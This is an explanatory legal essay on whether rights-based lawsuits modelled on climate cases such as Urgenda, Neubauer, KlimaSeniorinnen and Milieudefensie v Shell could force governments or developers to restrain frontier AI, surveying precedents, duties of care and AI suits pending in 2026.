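# Rights-based lawsuits against frontier AI development and the obstacles they face

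## How climate rights suits work and why they are a model for AI

In a rights-based suit, the claimant alleges a breach of a constitutional or human right, such as the right to life, rather than a breach of contract, consumer statute or ordinary injury law. Since 2015 people have brought such suits against governments over climate change, and in several countries they have won. The same reasoning might allow a court to order a government to restrain frontier AI because the danger breaches people's rights.

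Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Few companies do this work, and five of them are defendants in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a California court filing: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The term excludes many other AI harms, such as biased hiring software or fake pornography. Nobody knows how large the risk is. The plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. His figure is a guess, and other informed people guess far lower or far higher.

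### Three climate cases

Few climate lawsuits were based on rights before 2015. Rodríguez-Garavito's *Litigating the Climate Emergency* counts nineteen worldwide before that year and 148 more between 2015 and the end of 2021, spread over 38 countries and eleven international bodies. About 85 percent of the later cases targeted governments, and about 94 percent mainly sought faster emission cuts rather than better protection from floods and heat. Results were mixed. Three cases are the most useful for thinking about AI, because in each the judges decided whether a country's climate policy as a whole was good enough.

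The oldest of these suits is *Urgenda*. In 2013 the Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, and 886 citizens sued the Dutch state, arguing that it was endangering people in the Netherlands by cutting emissions too slowly. They relied on the duty of care in Dutch tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect the right to life and the right to private and family life. They won in the district court in 2015, on appeal in 2018, and in the Supreme Court in December 2019. The state was ordered to cut emissions by 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, rather than the 20 percent it had planned, but could choose how to do so. The government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam several years early. Emissions in 2020 were about 25 percent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic.

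Human rights played different roles in the successive judgments behind that victory. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes the human rights arguments as technically peripheral to a tort case, yet decisive, because the judges used them to determine how much care the state owed. This fits the 2015 judgment well, since the district court thought that a foundation could not invoke the Convention articles itself and so used them only as a guide to the duty of care. The appeal court disagreed and derived the duty directly from Articles 2 and 8, and the Supreme Court followed it. The later reasoning is much more useful to claimants challenging AI development outside the Netherlands, because it does not depend on Dutch tort law.

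*Neubauer* was a set of constitutional complaints against Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. Most of the claimants were young, among them the activist Luisa Neubauer, and some lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. They argued that the state was failing to protect their lives and health, and that weak targets now would restrict their freedom later. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the first argument because it could not find that the legislature had overstepped its discretion. It accepted the argument about freedom, reasoning roughly that the constitution commits the state to reaching climate neutrality at some point, while almost everything people do still causes emissions. If the law allows high emissions until 2030, the cuts afterwards will have to be drastic, and the people living through them will lose freedoms that an earlier start would have preserved. The law's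 generous allowance therefore already counts legally as a restriction on future freedom.

The court therefore held the targets incompatible with fundamental rights because the Act did not specify enough about the years from 2031, and it gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to fix this. Within a few months, Parliament raised the 2030 reduction target from 55 to 65 percent, added targets for the years after, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

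The court in *Neubauer* declined to find that Germany had failed to protect its citizens from climate change, though the ruling is easy to miscite as saying so. An AI claimant could try to borrow the reasoning that did succeed, arguing that a government that lets frontier AI advance unregulated may leave its citizens, some years on, with a choice between emergency restrictions and no control at all. This argument seems respectable, but the German judges could estimate how much of the country's remaining emissions budget Germany's climate law would use up by 2030, and nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI.

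Litigation over German climate policy continued after the victory. *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* reports that the environmental association BUND, one of the 2021 complainants, has gone back to the court with others over three newer laws. Jendrischik (2026) reported the new complaints on November 30, 2026, in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*. The complaints challenge a law on carbon capture, subsidies for gas-fired power plants and a law on buildings.

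The claimants in *KlimaSeniorinnen* were an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members. They had a particular grievance because heatwaves kill older women at a higher rate than most other people. Swiss authorities and courts rejected their case without examining whether the country's climate policy was adequate. They then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. In April 2024 its Grand Chamber found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8. Switzerland's own rules had critical gaps. It had never properly quantified how much it could still emit, and it had missed an earlier reduction target. The judges also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association a proper hearing.

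In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights let the Swiss authorities decide how much to cut emissions, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit. Within two months both chambers of the Swiss parliament had passed declarations that Switzerland was already doing enough, and in August the Swiss government largely agreed. The ruling had the weakest immediate effect of the three, but it probably has the widest legal reach, because it binds one state and guides the courts of 45 others.

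### Duties, standing and the two kinds of law

Human rights law limits what a state may do: the police may not torture a suspect or shoot a demonstrator. It also imposes positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect a right, including against private parties. If the authorities know that a factory is poisoning a town, they cannot defend themselves by pointing out that someone else owns it. The climate cases relied on positive obligations because the Dutch and Swiss governments were not themselves burning most of the fuel. A rights-based suit over AI would also rely on them, since private companies build nearly all frontier models.

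A positive obligation rarely dictates one course of action, and judges accept that governments have other things to spend money on. The European Court of Human Rights uses the term "margin of appreciation" for the latitude it leaves a state in choosing how to meet its duties. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court allowed Switzerland little latitude over whether to aim at adequate targets, but a good deal over how to reach them.

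Standing is the legal entitlement to bring a claim, which the European Court of Human Rights calls victim status. Courts require it so that people sue over harm to themselves rather than challenge any policy they dislike. This requirement is hard to meet when a danger threatens everyone, because no claimant can show that it threatens her in particular. The courts have not agreed on how to solve this problem. The German court allowed complaints from individuals but not from environmental associations, while the European Court accepted the association's complaint and rejected those of the four women.

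Climate suits can also be divided into public-law and private-law claims. In a public-law claim, someone challenges the state, in its role as a public authority, for breaking the constitution, a statute or a treaty, and asks the court to strike down a decision or require a new one. *Neubauer* and *KlimaSeniorinnen* were public-law claims. A private-law claim treats the two sides as equals. The claimant alleges that the defendant wronged them, for example through negligence, nuisance or a defective product, and seeks compensation or an order to stop. The claimant normally has to link the harm to that defendant's conduct, which is hard when the harm is global or has not happened yet.

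Rights claims and tort claims can overlap. Urgenda sued a state in an ordinary civil court for a civil wrong. Rights can also affect disputes between private parties, which lawyers call horizontal effect. In 2021, a Dutch court used human rights to interpret the duty of care that the oil company Shell owed under tort law, though an appeal court later overturned the resulting order. Most claimants nonetheless prefer to sue governments. According to Chatham House, this is because states are the traditional bearers of human rights obligations, while lawyers still dispute whether companies have them too.

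### What a claimant has to establish

No court has laid down a single test for these cases, but the three judgments together imply that a claimant must establish five things: a protected right, a defendant who owes a duty, a sufficiently proven danger, a measurable limit that the defendant fails to meet, and an order that the court may make. A claimant who establishes only four will probably lose or win only a declaration.

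Identifying a threatened right is the easy part of a suit against AI developers. Dutch judges found that climate change endangered life and home life, and AI that killed people on a large scale would plainly do the same. A permanent loss of human control without any deaths is a little harder to fit under an existing right, but *Neubauer* suggests that the protection of future freedom might cover it.

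A defendant who owes a duty is also available in principle, since every state that has signed the European Convention has positive obligations. But every country emits greenhouse gases that its own courts can order it to cut, whereas frontier AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, and a Dutch court cannot order the US government to regulate them. The Dutch state made a similar argument in *Urgenda*, that its share of world emissions was tiny, and the Supreme Court answered that each country must do its part. It is less clear what that part would be for a country with no frontier developer.

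Climate claimants had a great advantage in proving the danger because they could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments approve its summaries line by line, and a state that has approved the findings can hardly contest them in court. An AI claimant would have expert warnings, developers' own statements and a growing list of incidents. This evidence has some weight, but other experts would testify against it, and no government has endorsed an agreed estimate of the danger.

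The comparison looks weakest on the measurable limit, a number or testable condition by which a court can tell whether a defendant has done enough. Rodríguez-Garavito describes a two-part strategy that most climate claimants have followed. They ask the court to take its standard from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and from the IPCC's reports, then use human rights law to hold the government to that standard. The standard need not bind the state by itself. Chatham House explains that the Dutch judges used the European Court of Human Rights' "common ground" approach, under which a court may decide what a right requires by looking at treaties, declarations and scientific reports that together show where modern states agree, even if the defendant state has not ratified all of the treaties. The absence of a binding AI treaty would therefore not by itself defeat a claim. But a claimant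 would still need documents from which a judge could determine what a careful government does about frontier AI, and they would have to be specific enough for the judge to find that a government had fallen short.

The three courts differed in how much their orders specified. The Dutch judges set a figure and a date. The German judges set only a deadline by which parliament had to choose its own figures, and the Strasbourg judges found a violation but left Switzerland to decide how to remedy it. A claimant in an AI case who cannot name a figure might therefore still seek an order like the German one, such as a deadline for the legislature to adopt a plan, though the plan might not make anyone safer.

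### Where AI litigation stands in December 2026

Nobody appears to have brought a rights-based suit over catastrophic AI risk. The English, German and Dutch press had reported none by early December 2026, which is good evidence but not proof, because a filing covered only in another language could have gone unnoticed.

People have gone to court to stop AI development, but mostly under laws other than rights law. In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California judge to stop the five developers from building or deploying new models. They rely on the state's unfair competition law and, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), argue that the developers endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. In 2025 the scholar Tamlyn Hunt sued OpenAI in a federal court in Hawaii, seeking a pause on its products there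 until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called for. Hunt explains in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the claims were product liability, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance. In an earlier suit, described in Ettinger's *OpenAI sued for kickstarting the robot apocalypse*, a Florida woman sought a shutdown of OpenAI's AI development and listed autonomous weapons and privacy violations among her reasons.

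Human rights have come up in AI disputes, but not over this danger. At the start of December 2026, lawyers brought a complaint against OpenAI over climate damage before the UN Human Rights Council, according to Euronews' *OpenAI wegen Klimaschäden vor UN-Menschenrechtsrat verklagt* (2026). The Council is a political body and cannot issue a binding order.

The closest thing to a rights-based suit against a government comes from India, where anyone may petition the Supreme Court in the public interest. The lawyer Puneet Bhasin asked the court to recognise a right to protect one's thoughts and decisions from manipulation by social media and AI. On November 30, 2026 the judges declined to take up the petition. Roy, in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*, reports that they called the issue one of "seminal importance" and said an earlier privacy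 judgment already supplied the legal foundations for such a right. They refused to issue directions because they said policy was for the government to work out, and they sent Bhasin back to the ministry he had already written to. In August the same court had disposed of a petition for binding guidelines on AI ethics in much the same way, saying "We are not experts" (The Pioneer, *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics*, 2026).

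So Bhasin lost because the judges saw no order they could properly give, not because he lacked a right. OpenAI made a related argument in Hawaii, where it called regulating AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. The Dutch government said the same about emissions in *Urgenda*, but the argument failed, largely because the judges could take the 25 percent target from science and international commitments the state had already accepted, rather than invent a policy themselves.

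## Suing a government for what private developers do

A government facing a rights-based suit over frontier AI can argue, before the court considers policy, that it did not build the models. The claimant also cannot count on using human rights law against the companies that did. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid harming people's rights but have no legal duty to do so. A claimant relying on the right to life therefore normally has to show that the state itself acted wrongly by letting the companies carry on.

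### Private emissions and private models

Climate claimants started from much the same position. *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), by the climate law professor Harro van Asselt, cites a database that traces over 70 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions since the start of the Industrial Revolution to 78 companies. The figure is only a rough guide to private companies' share, because some of the 78 belong to states and the database counts fuel that their customers burned. But most emissions come from private activity, so the claimants relied on positive obligations.

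The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, gave the clearest account of why a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. In July 2025, it answered the UN General Assembly's question about what international law requires of states on climate change. Its answer is advisory and not binding, but judges elsewhere take such opinions seriously. The court said that a state has its own duty to regulate private actors with due diligence, which means roughly the care one can reasonably expect from a state with its means. Neglecting that duty is itself the wrongful act, so nobody has to attribute the company's conduct to the state. The court was responding to some states' argument that they could not be responsible for private emissions because these are not state conduct. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International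 Court of Justice* (2025) gives the example of a state that fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction.

The judges also said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if it has caused no damage. Causation matters when someone seeks compensation. This would help someone suing over AI development, who would be seeking to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

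Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the opinion creates no direct duties for companies. The opinion may still apply to the United States despite its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, because the duties also exist outside the climate treaties, but Chatham House thinks the US is unlikely to comply in the short term. Van Asselt contrasts the ICJ's opinion with a more detailed climate opinion that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had issued three weeks earlier. Unlike the ICJ, the Inter-American judges listed what states must demand of companies, including checks for climate harm along the whole value chain and disclosure of emissions, with stricter supervision for the companies that create the most risk.

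A claimant in an AI case can borrow the structure of the ICJ's reasoning more easily than the rule itself. The court applied a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and its passage on human rights concerns measures to protect the climate. An AI system that killed people without damaging the environment would fall outside both. The court also quoted a wider rule from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned sea mines in Albanian waters: a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That rule could cover a dangerous AI laboratory, but only another state could rely on it before the ICJ, and the defendant could dispute whether it had acted "knowingly".

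The parallel with climate weakens further because governments were already involved in the fossil fuel industry. They license drilling, tax petrol and subsidise fuel, and courts can review those decisions. The ICJ named exploration licences and subsidies among the state conduct that may be wrongful. No European or American government issues licences to train a frontier model. Local authorities approve data centres and their power supply, but those permits cover land and electricity, not what a model can do.

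Governments had also promised to cut emissions, and the Dutch and Swiss judgments partly held them to that promise. Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets a national target and must make it more demanding every five years. The ICJ held that states have only limited discretion in setting this target. No state has accepted a comparable commitment on AI.

AI claimants do have one advantage over climate claimants. The Dutch state argued that its share of global emissions was tiny, but the home state of a frontier developer could hardly make a similar argument. A frontier model usually comes from one developer headquartered in one country, and if the model caused a catastrophe, there would be little doubt about which government had been best able to prevent it. For the home state of a large developer, a frontier AI case therefore looks more like a case about a dangerous factory than one about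 climate change, and the law on dangerous factories is older and firmer.

### The duty to regulate dangerous activities

The leading European case arose from a methane explosion in April 1993 at the municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. A landslide followed and buried slum houses below the tip. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of the man who later brought the case. Two years earlier, experts reporting to a local court had warned that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The city council took no urgent measures, resisted a recommendation from the prime minister's environment office to bring the tip up to standard, and opposed a district mayor's attempt to have it temporarily closed.

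In *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. The judges said the duty to protect life applies to any activity, "whether public or not", that may endanger life, especially inherently dangerous industrial activities. States must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of these industrial activities, with rules suited to the particular activity and its level of risk. The rules must compel everyone concerned to take practical safety measures. They must also provide for informing the public about the danger and detecting faults and mistakes.

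The words "whether public or not" went further than the case required, since the city ran the tip, but later judgments have applied the duty to private activity. The European Court of Human Rights (2025), in a guide to its environmental case law, mentions a private metallurgical company that exposed people to asbestos at work. It also describes *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), about the illegal dumping and burning of hazardous waste on private land in Campania, where the duty applied even though Italy had never authorised the dumping. So a government could hardly defend itself by saying that it never licensed AI development, because the lack of licensing would be a large part of the complaint.

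*Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) extended the duty to natural hazards. Mudslides had killed people in a Russian town in July 2000, and the court found that the authorities had failed to protect residents from a foreseeable danger. The same line of cases also limits the duty. A state that skips a measure required by its own law may still fulfil the duty by other means, and judges must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it.

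It is unclear whether frontier AI would count as a dangerous activity. The court's list so far includes a reservoir, nuclear weapons tests, a secret rocket fuel works, a plant for decommissioning weapons and, since *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a state's alleged failure to combat climate change, but not software. Turkey warned in *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* that such a broad reading of the right to life might make merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station a violation. The judges replied that the contingency of the danger did not stop the right from applying, but would matter in deciding whether the state had done wrong. That reasoning would help an AI claimant, although in later cases the court has required a real and immediate risk before applying the right at all.

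The simplicity of the remedy would be harder to match. Turkey needed to install pipes in the rubbish tip to vent the gas. Its own regulations required them, they were standard practice, and the judges thought they would not have cost too much. The court therefore did not have to design a waste policy for Istanbul to find that the state had failed. Nobody can yet say with the same confidence what the equivalent measure would be for frontier AI.

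### The argument from precaution

Three law professors in Hong Kong have made a full-length case that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument of Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, has four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. The right to life imposes a positive obligation on states.
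3. This obligation covers grave threats even when the evidence for them is uncertain.
4. Extinction from AI is such a threat, so states must regulate AI.

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns the environment, but Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has spread beyond environmental law. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology apply it to public health, and an EU court has recognised it as a general principle of EU law. The European Court of Human Rights invoked it in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), when it found that Romania had failed to assess industrial risks properly.

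They present the contrary authorities fairly, though mostly in the footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the subject, argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. In the ICJ's 2025 opinion, the judges called precaution a guiding principle for interpreting other rules and tied it to the care that states owe in preventing environmental harm. This does not support the broader view, because a guiding principle can make an existing duty more demanding but probably cannot create a new duty about AI.

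Lawyers and scholars also disagree about what precaution demands where it applies. On a mild reading, it only permits a government to regulate before harm is proven, which helps the government when a company or trading partner challenges the regulation. A claimant needs the stronger reading, that the government must act. Druzin and colleagues defend this reading and think it would be logical to go further and require AI developers to prove their products safe before selling them, since developers ought to understand the dangers best. They concede that this shift in the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ declined to adopt it in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

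Critics such as John McGinnis, an American law professor, object that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial while there is no consensus that the danger exists. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and does not require a full weighing of costs and benefits before action. They add that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. This reply is a good defense of mandatory testing or incident reporting, but it is weaker if the claimant wants development to stop, because AI may also save lives through better medicine, and a government could then cite the right to life in its own defense.

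The step about positive obligations is by far the safest. The European Court of Human Rights and the Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, both accept that states must protect life from private parties. This duty also covers disease and mudslides, so it does not matter that the threat might come from a machine. The exception is the United States, where courts generally find no constitutional duty to protect people from private harm.

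Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on the Human Rights Committee for the claim that uncertain threats suffice. The committee has said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, including threats that end up killing nobody. However, it has expressly endorsed precaution only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. They also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas and the committee considered threats ten to fifteen years away. The committee found violations of other rights but rejected the islanders' right-to-life claim, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government defending an AI lawsuit would probably cite that reasoning.

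A deeper difficulty is that the judgments on dangerous activities mostly concern hazards whose existence was not in dispute. Engineers knew that methane explodes, and at what concentration, but not when the Ümraniye tip would explode. Druzin and colleagues themselves distinguish dangers that scientists agree are possible, but whose likelihood is unclear, from dangers whose existence scientists dispute, and they put extinction from AI in the second group. A court would have to go further than these precedents to require a state to act on a disputed danger.

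Even if a court accepted the whole argument, it would still have to decide what the state must do, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave this open. They repeat the Strasbourg list of licensing, operation, security and supervision, add continuing risk assessment and the prosecution of people responsible for lethal systems, and say that the specific forms of regulation are beyond their scope. That is reasonable in a law article but a serious gap in a lawsuit, because a government can claim to have met such a vague duty by passing almost any law.

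European governments would certainly argue that they already regulate frontier AI. Druzin and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. But the Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and signatories to the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 undertake to assess risks including loss of control. A claimant in Europe would therefore have to prove that the regulation is inadequate, which is much harder than proving that there is none.

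### What governments know and control in 2026

In the Istanbul case, the court held it against the authorities that they had received the warning, set up the tip and authorised its operation. A claimant in an AI case would look for similar evidence of the government's knowledge and involvement. In 2026 the most striking evidence comes from the United States.

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About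 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The US government is also a customer. According to a June 2026 report in The Next Web, the military's Maven targeting system was running on Anthropic's Claude when it helped to select targets in the war on Iran. Public money could matter too, since the ICJ included subsidies in the conduct that can make a state responsible even when private companies produce the emissions. But a grant or tax break that pays for building more capable models would be better evidence than a purchase, because buying an industry's products does not by itself give a government control over the industry.

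This evidence is stronger proof of the government's control than of its knowledge. A government that has forced a company to withdraw its two best models cannot easily argue that regulating frontier AI is an impossible burden. It is less clear what officials have learned from their access to models. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so a claimant would have to obtain the test results through the court. Those results would help the defence if they showed nothing alarming. Because officials get access shortly before release, they also learn little about models that a developer uses only internally.

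Claimants can also cite an older document, the White House's 2023 update to its plan for AI research, which listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks that remained. This shows that officials took the idea seriously enough to write it down. The expert report on the Istanbul tip was much more specific, identifying a particular site, gas and missing safety device.

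The government would cite the same facts to argue that it is already acting. It examines models before release and has intervened when it saw reason to, and judges give states wide latitude in choosing their means. Under the European case law this is a reasonable defence but not a complete one. Turkey also had safety regulations, but it lost because the authorities had let the rubbish tip operate in breach of them and had no coherent system of supervision. The European judges also require states to compel everyone concerned to take safety measures, which a framework that companies are free to decline does not do. The American arrangement would therefore probably fall short, unless the government could show that companies cannot in practice decline to take part.

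But the US government, which has the most control over frontier AI, is among the hardest to sue on this theory. The United States is not a party to the European Convention, so no European judge will apply that standard to it. It ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but never accepted the optional protocol that allows individuals to complain. Only another state could take the matter to the Human Rights Committee, which could do no more than make recommendations.

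### People in other countries

Most of the people a frontier model might endanger live outside its developer's home country. Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means its territory, so a claimant abroad has to explain why the developer's home state owes her protection.

In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young people living in Portugal sued Portugal and 32 other European states, arguing that those states' greenhouse gas emissions were harming them at home. Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, a state generally owes human rights duties only to people on its own territory. The exceptions are narrow, such as when a state controls foreign land or its agents have power over a person abroad. The judges accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that there is some causal link between those emissions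 and harm to people elsewhere, and that climate change is an existential problem for humankind. But in April 2024 they refused to create a new exception and dismissed the complaints against the 32 other states. According to the Court's guide, they left open the case of more localised harm across a border, but an AI catastrophe would hardly be localised.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had reached the opposite conclusion in November 2017, in an advisory opinion known as OC-23/17. It considered who controls the dangerous activity rather than who controls the victim, so a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity originated in its territory or under its authority. Druzin and colleagues consider it clear that this covers AI developed within a state. The reasoning does extend to AI, since a government can supervise a laboratory wherever the people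 harmed live. But the legal authority is weaker than they suggest, because the opinion concerned environmental damage and the United States has never ratified the court's convention. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view of activities that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on people abroad, but the US government rejects that view. The ICJ could have settled the question in July 2025 but found that it did not need to, since the answer depends on the wording of each treaty.

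Someone in Lisbon currently has little hope of using the European Convention against Britain over a model that Google DeepMind builds in London, although someone in London can try. The Lisbon claimant can sue Portugal, but Portugal cannot license or inspect a laboratory in London or California. It can regulate the models that companies offer on its own market, mostly through EU law, and press for international rules. On climate, the ICJ treated co-operation as a legal duty that requires states to make good-faith efforts towards collective action but does not oblige them to conclude a treaty. If a court extended that duty to AI, the claimant might win an order that Portugal negotiate more seriously, but developers could continue their work during the negotiations.

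## Suing the developers directly

A claimant who cannot sue the right government could sue the developer instead. She would have to rely on national law, because only states and a few international bodies can join human rights treaties. In some countries, constitutional rights have direct horizontal effect, so she can invoke them against the company. In others they have only indirect effect, so she brings a private-law claim, such as negligence, and the judge uses the constitutional right to interpret that law.

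### Constitutional rights against private parties

South Africa has the clearest text on direct effect. Under section 8(2) of its constitution, a provision of the Bill of Rights binds private people and companies as far as it is applicable, given the nature of the right and of the duty it imposes. Judges therefore decide for each right whether it binds a private party. In *Juma Musjid* (2011), a private trust wanted to evict a public school from its land. The Constitutional Court held that the trust must not interfere with the pupils' right to a basic education, but did not have to provide that education itself. The trust eventually got its eviction, after officials had arranged other schools. The distinction between interfering and providing would favour a claimant against an AI developer, since she would be asking the company to stop endangering her rather than to provide anything.

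In Colombia, anyone can bring a *tutela*, a request for immediate protection of a fundamental right, and the judge must decide within ten days. Article 86 of the constitution allows a tutela against a private party if it provides a public service, if its conduct seriously and directly affects the collective interest, or if the claimant is subordinate to it or defenceless against it. A frontier developer could plausibly meet the second or third condition. But a tutela is meant for a concrete threat to the claimant's own rights, and Colombian law generally sends claims about shared interests to a slower procedure.

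In India, the Supreme Court recognised direct effect in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), which arose from a minister's public remarks about a rape case. Four of the five judges held that people can enforce the constitutional rights to free speech and to life and liberty against private parties as well as the state. Justice B. V. Nagarathna disagreed, partly because ordinary law already provides remedies for most wrongs between private people. The majority said very little about which private parties owe these duties or how a court should enforce them, so a claimant could cite the ruling but could hardly predict how a judge would apply it.

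Germany is the classic example of indirect effect. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed Nazi propaganda. The civil courts ordered Lüth to stop, under a Civil Code provision against intentionally harming others in an immoral way. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned that order. It reasoned that the basic rights express values that apply throughout the legal system, so a civil judge who interprets a vague term such as "immoral" must take free speech into account. Lüth therefore won under the Civil Code, without having to show that the right to free speech bound Harlan.

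Indirect effect is more widely accepted than direct effect. It probably also suits someone suing an AI developer better, because private law already has orders, defences and rules of evidence for disputes with companies. A court relied on it to make the most ambitious order yet against a company over climate change.

### Milieudefensie v Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell in 2019 together with six other organisations and more than 17,000 individuals. Like Urgenda, they relied on the part of the Dutch Civil Code that makes it a civil wrong to breach unwritten standards of proper conduct. Judges have to work out what those standards are.

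On May 26, 2021, the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The judges used the rights to life and to private and family life to determine how much care Shell owed, and the UN's Guiding Principles as evidence of what people may expect from a large company. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations, the energy it bought and the fuel its customers burned, which accounted for most of the total. Shell had to achieve the cut in its own operations but only had to make a serious effort on the rest. The figure came from IPCC scenarios that keep warming near 1.5 degrees, in which global emissions fall by about 45 percent by 2030. The judges thought Shell should do at least as well as the world as a whole.

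Shell appealed, and on November 12, 2024, The Hague Court of Appeal set the order aside. The court nevertheless agreed with the claimants that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right and that human rights inform a company's duty of care. It reasoned that a company that contributes substantially to the problem and has the power to help solve it must limit its emissions, even if no statute specifies by how much. It also rejected Shell's argument that EU climate legislation already settled what the company had to do.

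The judges refused to order the specific emissions cut the claimants wanted. Shell had set a target of halving emissions from its own operations and the energy it bought by 2030, from 2016 levels, and had cut them by 31 percent by the end of 2023. The judges therefore saw no threatened breach to prevent. On customers' emissions, they did not find enough scientific agreement on a percentage that an individual oil and gas company must meet. They could not rely on a world average, because the scenarios differ by sector and fuel. Coal has to decline faster than gas, for example, and a company that sells gas to a customer who used to burn coal may raise its own emissions while lowering the world's. The judges also doubted that the order would work, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel that others had produced, and a competitor would sell it instead.

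Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025, and the court had not ruled by the end of the year. It could decide that the appeal judges required too much certainty, but it reviews only points of law, so it would not establish the scientific agreement that was missing.

### A duty of care without an agreed limit

A claimant against an AI developer could use the first half of the appeal judgment. The judges based the duty on Shell's contribution to the problem and its power to reduce it. By that standard, the case against a frontier developer is stronger than the case against Shell, which accounts for a small share of world emissions. A German court used similar reasoning in *Lliuya v RWE* (2025), accepting that a large emitter can in principle be liable under ordinary property law, though the claimant lost. But the Dutch judges started from a danger that governments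 and scientists had agreed on for decades, whereas a court hearing an AI case would have to decide whether the danger exists before it considered the duty.

The second half of the judgment is more discouraging. Milieudefensie had an agreed global figure for emissions cuts but lost because there was no agreement on how much of it applied to Shell. An AI claimant would very likely lose if she asked a Dutch court to order a developer to reduce catastrophic risk by some percentage, because there is no agreed figure for that risk even globally. She would need a claim that does not depend on a percentage.

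The appeal judges in Milieudefensie's case against Shell observed that the company's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care, but they did not decide the point because Milieudefensie had not asked them to stop any particular investment. A court can assess a single project without deciding how much the company may emit in total. A similar claim against an AI developer could ask the court to bar it from starting a particular training run, or from letting a model work unsupervised on its successor, until someone independent has tested the safeguards. The judge would still need some basis for calling the project careless, but could compare it with what other developers do or with what the defendant has promised.

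Lawsuits that rely on a company's own promises give a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. The easiest company to sue would be one that made a strong promise and then abandoned it. A developer that publishes a safety policy and follows it can argue that there is no threatened breach, even if the policy is weak. Shell's own target helped it in a similar way, because the judges saw that the company was on course to meet it.

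### The San Francisco suit

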